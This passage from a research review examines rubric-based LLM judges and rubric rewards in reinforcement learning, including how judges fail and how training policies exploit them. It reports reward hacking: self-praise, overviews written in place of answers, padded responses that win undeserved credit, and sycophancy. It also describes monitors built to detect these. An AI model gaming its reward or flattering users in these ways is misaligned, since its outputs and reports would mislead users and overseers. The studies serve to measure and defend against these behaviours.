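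The strength of the model that writes the rubric also matters. When the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 57.0%, the same as without a rubric. When DeepSeek V4 Flash judged with its own rubrics, its accuracy rose by 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 and fell by 1.7 on RewardBench. On RubricBench, judges that scored above 50% without a rubric gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points from writing one. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that generated rubrics make little difference, on average, for strong judges.

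That average combines large gains and large losses. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the parts of RewardBench 2, with and without rubrics from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| Mathematics | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| Focus | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| Factuality | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Safety | 69.6% | 53.4% |

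RubricBench shows a similar pattern. With its own rubrics, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points on instruction following and 35 on chat, gained nothing on science and mathematics, and lost 2.5 on safety. With the experts' rubrics, its accuracy on safety rose from 31.3% to 95.0%. The experts had specified when a response should refuse, which models often fail to do in their own rubrics. Generated rubrics will therefore look useful on a benchmark with many formatting instructions and harmful on one with many safety prompts.

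### What the generated criteria miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five automatic systems with the experts' criteria. The system with the best coverage recovered 54% of the experts' criteria, but 69% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. An unmatched criterion may still be valid, but it reduces the weight of the criteria that matter.

One user in RubricBench asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The generated rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%. A model that overlooks implicit intent when it judges a response can also overlook it when it writes the criteria.

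Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the experts' rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

Yue and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures when it used generated rubrics. Missing criteria accounted for 34% and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24%. They attribute these problems mainly to the model writing each rubric without seeing the responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because RubricBench's experts hadn't seen the responses either.

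The experts' result is also weaker evidence for splitting than it appears. Judges used a list of criteria in both rubric conditions, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between the conditions measures the value of better criteria. For a technical question, an expert's criteria may supply part of the solution. A test of splitting itself would give the judge the same expert knowledge in a paragraph and ask for one overall verdict.

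Yue and colleagues' own method, Eval-Skill, suggests that the knowledge matters more than the format. It produces one fixed set of instructions for each domain, using 100 labelled examples. The instructions can include principles, a procedure for comparing responses, and rules that apply only in certain cases. They raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, and on its safety prompts from 69.6% to 93.3%. Part of that gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's standards, which have to be guessed when a rubric is written from the prompt alone.

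The same study also tested a trained judge without rubrics, a control missing from the earlier comparisons of trained rubric systems. On RewardBench 2, the judge from Rubric-ARM, the most accurate of those systems, scored 62.0% without rubrics and 60.8% with the system's rubrics. On RewardBench, it scored 85.5% without them and 79.4% with them. At least on these two benchmarks, Rubric-ARM's advantage over an untrained Qwen3-8B judge came from training the judge, not from giving it criteria.

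### Many small questions against one verdict

In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) replaced the single verdict with a vote. They had a judge choose between responses in 1,985 pairs from RewardBench. The judge then turned its mistakes into narrow questions. Each question has a condition for when it applies, such as the prompt involving code, and a property on which to compare the responses. The researchers grouped these questions into about 25 topics. For each new pair, the judge selects the relevant topics and answers each of their questions with A, B or "not applicable", and the response with more votes wins.

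The table compares this with a single verdict given after written reasoning, on 1,000 other pairs. The accuracies exclude pairs where the vote was tied.

| Judge | One verdict | Vote | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two weaker judges did significantly worse with the vote. Leaving out ties also makes the vote look more accurate than it is. If a coin toss settled every tie, Qwen2-VL-7B would reach 62.8% with the vote, compared with 69.1% for a single verdict on all the pairs.

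This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that many easy questions beat one hard one. The questions came from labelled mistakes, so the vote had information that the single verdict lacked. The vote also needed far more calls, about 282 per pair with ten questions per topic, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with two questions per topic.

Safety again produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on a set of requests that a model should refuse, but its accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the judge applying safety questions where they weren't relevant. Researchers can use the votes to trace such an error to particular questions, which is the method's main advantage over a single verdict.

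### Whether the verdicts are independent

Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose that a judge answers 25 questions about a pair and each answer favours the better response 65% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the n answers carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

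independent ones. With 25 answers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three, and a majority of three is right only 72% of the time. Asking more questions then adds very little.

Educational researchers have long studied one cause of such correlation, the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression spills over into marks for separate qualities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in language models that graded student essays. After using a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, Sunkavalli measured the correlation between what remained of the separate marks. The median correlation was 0.31 when six inexpensive models gave all the marks in one call, and 0.16 when they gave each mark in a separate call.

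Trained human raters showed at least as much halo as the models. On one set of essays, the two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47, and the models had a median of 0.19. On another, the figures were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the models. These figures depend on the method of analysis. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human raters without the models, their correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. The results are not evidence that models show more halo than people.

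Earlier work found that a response's style affected judgements of its substance. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) proposed separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and tested them on 40 questions. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) credits the separate ratings with making it easier to distinguish style from substance. The models involved are now obsolete. Hosking and colleagues' *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) studied people, so its findings depend less on the models of the time. It found that varying how assertive a response sounded distorted people's annotations of its errors. Tone can therefore influence people's judgements even when they are asked specifically about errors.

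A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on the other criteria it sees. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts when it sees each criterion alone with its verdicts when it sees the whole rubric. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 89% of criteria. But a rubric had up to ten criteria, and all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeating the same evaluation gave the same result at least 98% of the time. Changing only the order of the criteria could also reverse a verdict.

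The researchers trained judges to reason about each criterion in a full rubric as they would if they saw it alone. On scientific questions, Qwen3-8B's verdicts were fully consistent for 59% of responses after this training, up from 22%. The training target was the judge's own verdict on the isolated criterion, which can be wrong, so greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether models are more accurate when they judge each criterion in a separate call. They gave three judges about 5,000 human-labelled pairs of a text and a criterion. Judging the whole rubric at once was slightly more accurate, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without one set of essays by language learners, the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points, and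 none was clear. Judging the whole rubric at once also cost about 45% less for the first two judges and 18% less for the third.

Judging each aspect in a separate call changed 24% of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts, compared with 14% when the researchers repeated the same whole-rubric request, but the changes largely cancelled out. Separate calls make a judge's scores for different aspects more distinct, but there is little evidence that they make the scores more accurate.

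Using different judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On 84 of the errors Jev was most confident about, the three language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking the middle verdict of the three was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge.

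### How judges weigh the criteria

Feuer and colleagues' *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined how GPT-4o mini, now an old model, weighs a list of criteria when it gives one overall verdict. When it had no instructions on priorities, its verdicts depended heavily on some criteria and hardly at all on others.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer judges, even when the judges had the experts' rubrics. In one pair, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, then chose B because it explained the problem better. In another pair, both responses failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that met more criteria. Errors like these help explain why accuracy stopped at about 85%.

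Chen and colleagues describe two biases that earlier work attributes to listing the aspects of quality. A judge may ignore anything that isn't on the list, and each added aspect creates more opportunities for one verdict to affect another. A fixed formula for combining the verdicts would stop the judge from changing the weights, but it wouldn't reduce either bias.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

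Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the verdict is right, so it can hide poor reasoning. As mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues estimated in their study of written human feedback that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique.

Simple arithmetic shows how guessing could produce such a figure. Suppose that a judge finds the real reason for preferring a response in a share s of pairs and tosses a coin in the rest. Then

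accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

share of right verdicts with a flawed reason = (1 − s)/(1 + s)

If a judge finds the real reason in 59% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, it is right 79% of the time, and 26% of its right verdicts have a flawed reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on HelpSteer3, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, was 82%. Real judges don't toss coins, but the example shows that a judge can be right about 80% of the time while finding the real reason in only about 60% of cases.

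A critique counted as flawed if its main points did not match those of a human critic. This measure agreed with Wang and colleagues' own labels for 92% of the 49 critiques they checked. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether each critique was correct, it agreed with their labels for only 73%, so a second language model is a poor substitute for a human critique.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded a judge with 7 billion parameters both for choosing the right response and for matching the human critiques. The scores they list for seven benchmarks average 63.4% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. Their table gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match those scores.

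Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, give the judge more detailed feedback. One model learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another checks whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. The score for the critique is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number left out and e the number that the critique gets wrong. A critique that covers three points, leaves out one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. An error costs more than an omission. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when it also chooses the right response, so it can't earn a reward for a plausible critique with the wrong verdict.

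Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, the first model generated the key points based on its training. Li and colleagues trained a judge built on Gemma 3 12B with and without the bonus, with the method otherwise unchanged. The bonus reduced the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1% and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 68.2% to 70.3%.

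Some improvement in the critiques is to be expected, because both the bonus and the final measurement reward agreement with human critics. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, since most of the benchmarks did not supply any of those critiques. But it is evidence for using separate criteria to improve a holistic judge, rather than to replace its judgement. After training, the judge no longer receives a list of key points, and it writes one critique and gives one overall verdict.

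## What happens to a model trained on separate judgements

A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of responses only weakly predicts how well a policy trained on its scores will perform, so researchers also train policies on rubric scores and measure the results.

### Gains from rubrics and checklists

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, and the rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, GPT-4o mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy.

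The researchers tried two ways of scoring with a rubric. In one, the judge checked each criterion and a program applied the usual weighted formula. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, either on their own or against the reference answer.

The single rating that used the rubric did best overall. Compared with ratings that used neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which contains medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The study therefore supports giving the judge written criteria, but not combining separate verdicts by formula.

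A smaller experiment, with training prompts taken from HealthBench itself, helps separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer.

| What the judge saw when giving its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Response only | 23.9% |
| Response and reference answer | 31.7% |
| Response and a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Response and a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
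| Response and a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone added 8.1 points and a reference answer alone added 7.8, so the two were about equally useful. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, though they call the improvement significant.

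The HealthBench gains may overstate the improvement for two reasons. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, so it rewards the same kind of behaviour as the training did. In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was much smaller. The study also didn't compare rubrics with a trained reward model.

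Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using 130,000 real user requests. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter model read several responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways a response could fail. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each request. The larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and a program checked items such as required keywords.

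The response with the higher weighted score became the preferred one in each pair. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one checklist item and trained the policy on them with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without scoring new responses during training. For comparison, they trained other policies on pairs labelled by two reward models or by the same judge without a checklist.

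IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a policy follows explicit instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its responses to general requests beat those of a reference model. The Arena-Hard figures below are corrected for style, and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
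| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B scalar reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only method that improved the policy on all five tests. Training on it also beat training on the same judge's overall score on every test, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. This is some of the best evidence that training on separate judgements can produce a better policy. The program checks explain only part of the gain, since the policy trained without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

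The paper's title overstates these results. Training with the Skywork model produced a better policy on both tests of general requests. That model belongs to the 2024 generation, which Skywork-Reward-V2 later surpassed. InFoBench and FollowBench also count how many stated requirements a response meets, which is close to what the checklist rewarded.

Scoring four fixed aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, also did better than one overall score on most tests. But its FollowBench result is unreliable, because its scores for the three hardest levels are identical to those for one overall score, and its five levels average 70.1, not the reported 72.6.

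In early experiments, the checklist also led to reward hacking. The policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and match the request's tone.

### Credit that the judge should not have given

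*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, examines how much of a rising rubric score is real improvement. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with GRPO, using a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses with the same rubrics, but the policy never trained on the panel's verdicts. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

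Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had just started giving credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
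| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising exploitation rate doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is making more mistakes. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong, the rate is 39%. If 39 new credits are wrong later in training, but only 21 are correct, the rate is 65%. But the weak judge's reward also kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so undeserved credit was building up. The exploitation rate rose by about as much for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

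Results were similar on HealthBench, scored by GPT-4.1. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The study reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but the published scores give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near it. Training with the weak judge therefore did improve the policy but went on too long. This is relevant to *Rubrics as Rewards*, which trained a similar policy with the same weak judge.

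Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify about 53,000 cases of undeserved credit. The painkiller rubric from earlier can illustrate the three kinds of error:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The criterion asks for the dose and the waiting time, and the judge accepts a response that gives only the dose.
- *Credit for unstated content* (34.6%). The criterion requires a warning that doubling the dose is dangerous. The response says only to follow the label, and the judge infers the warning.
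- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The criterion asks for the maximum daily dose, and the judge accepts the maximum single dose or a general remark about safe dosing.

Giving credit for unstated content can be reasonable when any reader would make the same inference, but in training it removes the incentive to state the point clearly. The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the proportions of the three errors were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single claims should reduce the first kind of error but would not stop a judge from reading too much into a response.

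### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A policy can also raise its score by meeting criteria that the judge applies correctly, while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

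The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five aspects and overall.

| Aspect | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

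Longer responses contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall rather than because the policy had become more careless. For a given prompt, responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher (−0.01). The rubrics rewarded each added fact but did little to penalise errors.

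However, the judges in the comparison without rubrics had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Conciseness was one of the five aspects, and relevance also covered padding, so this was not a neutral overall judgement. A judge with different instructions might have preferred the longer responses more often. The result is therefore best read as a conflict between two ways of splitting the judgement, one based on lists of required content and the other on general aspects that include faults. It doesn't show that one overall verdict is a better reward.

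Human judgements would help to settle which assessment is right, but the study used language models for both. The researchers compared the panel with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria, but no experts rated whole responses. On a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By that measure the panel was hardly better than the judge it was checking, so some of the strong judge's supposed mistakes may have been the panel's.

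The researchers trained each policy only once per setting, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Their evidence about the cause is correlational, because they didn't test it directly by training another policy on rubrics with more weight on faults. On HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained policy's overall rating, given without rubrics, fell by only 0.24. But the policy had trained on the same rubrics as before, so the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller drop.

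Adding criteria about mistakes may not be enough. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the criteria about common mistakes left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

### Revising the criteria

One solution is to add criteria once the policy makes the mistakes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) updated each rubric during training. Their method compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. The model o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, and a further step removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per prompt.

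The method targets problems that nobody would think to list in advance. In earlier work, policies learned to praise their own answers, for instance by describing their advice as the most relevant, and judges accepted these claims. A rubric can also fail to reward useful additions. If a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide mentions only that limewater turns milky, it gives no credit for explaining that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

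Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric leaves some out, the error in the training update is at most

typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

The gradient is the direction in which a small parameter change makes a response more probable. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound only if the criterion belongs in the true reward. The bound does not cover bad criteria, which o3-mini could also propose.

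On general and expert prompts, the method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people. The evaluation rubrics did not include the new criteria, so the policy couldn't raise its score just by meeting them, but the evaluation still relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring responses with rubrics. o3-mini was also instructed to use positive weights, so although new criteria can describe faults to avoid, the method doesn't directly correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also warn that updating rubrics and policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift.

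Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, refine the rubrics before training and concentrate on the best responses. Their reasoning starts from the e^(score/β) weighting that a KL penalty produces, as in the earlier example of brief and detailed answers. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The share of the trained policy's responses that come from the top tenth of scores is then

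(e^10 − e^9) / (e^10 − 1) = 63%

The bottom tenth supplies fewer than 1 in 10,000. Mixing up two poor responses therefore has almost no effect, but the order of the best ones matters a great deal.

In this method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. The method uses the rubric to score a pool of responses from strong models, asks GPT-4.1 for criteria that distinguish the best two, and then repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B, which its developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions.

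| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a strong model's responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

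Better and more varied examples produced better rubrics. Training with the unrefined rubrics produced a worse policy than plain imitation on general and health prompts, so separate criteria were not an advantage in themselves. GPT-4.1 was deliberately used both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, which keeps the standard constant but hides any fault that GPT-4.1 overlooks. On HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, the score rose from 0.300 with the unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

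Developers can also combine rubrics with rewards that don't depend on a judge's opinion. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

### Detecting hacking during training

If a policy starts to exploit its judge, developers need to notice before the damage is done. The training reward is of little help, because in all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues it peaked at or near the end. They propose a measure that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its responses and calculate how probable those responses would be without the rubric:

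gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A gap of −0.1 means each token is typically about 90% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of when that reward did. Developers could have used the gap to decide roughly when to stop training with the weak judge. But it doesn't show whether the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics rated the resulting policy below the original.

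Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses

training reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bias bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response contains a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The four features are specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Hacking has begun when the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score has grown and the feature has become common in high-scoring responses.

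The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of explicit instructions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began as early as step 68 for blessings in medical conversations and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. Hacking started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful responses, because ordinary training then also made it more common. This pattern held within both datasets, though each had only three runs with hacking.

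The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. Training on medical conversations raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with this bonus. The added biases are cruder than most real ones, and 0.5 is a large bonus, so the results show how reward hacking can develop but not how often it happens in practice.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has spread and narrows down when the spread began. It doesn't repair the reward. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Two simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six cases. The comparison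 included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Splitting the reward to reduce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence provided. Its training data pairs each question with two passages that support opposite answers. In some prompts, the user claims authority and asserts one of the answers. A good model should follow the passage whether or not the user applies pressure.

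The reward has five terms. Most of them compare the response with the answer that the model gave to the same passage without pressure:

- *Pressure resistance* rewards a response for not contradicting that answer.
- *Context fidelity* rewards it for agreeing with that answer.
- *Position consistency* rewards it for taking the passage's side when the passage contradicts the user.
- The *agreement penalty* lowers the reward for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion.
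- *Factual correctness* applies only to mathematics and physics.

A small language model trained to recognise agreement and contradiction between texts provides most of the scores. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, so GRPO still receives a single number.

The researchers then removed one term at a time and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The columns show how much answers changed under pressure, how well they followed the passage, how much they differed between opposing passages, and how much they hedged or agreed with the user.

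| Reward | Change under pressure (lower is better) | Follows passage (higher is better) | Difference between passages (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Without pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Without context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Without position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
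| Without agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Without factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing any of the first four terms mainly affected the corresponding measure. This suggests that a policy can learn several behaviours from one weighted sum without large trade-offs between them. However, the same small model supplied both the rewards and the measurements, so a policy that exploited that model's errors would also score better in the table.

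The fifth term has the same formula as the one for context fidelity, so including both on factual questions only gives more weight to one comparison. The main results for this model also probably contain a copying error, since its scores after training are identical for factual questions and questions of opinion.

SycophancyEval, a test that the researchers did not design, provides better evidence. In one part, the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Training reduced the rate of sycophantic answers on this part by 16 to 17 percentage points across five models, although the training data contained no such prompts. The rates after training were still between 53% and 64%. On another benchmark, the policies became less likely to validate users excessively, but no better at challenging a false premise or a user's moral framing.

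The study doesn't include a policy trained on the same data with a single overall score, so the improvement could come as much from the paired passages, which make sycophancy easy to detect, as from splitting the reward into five terms.
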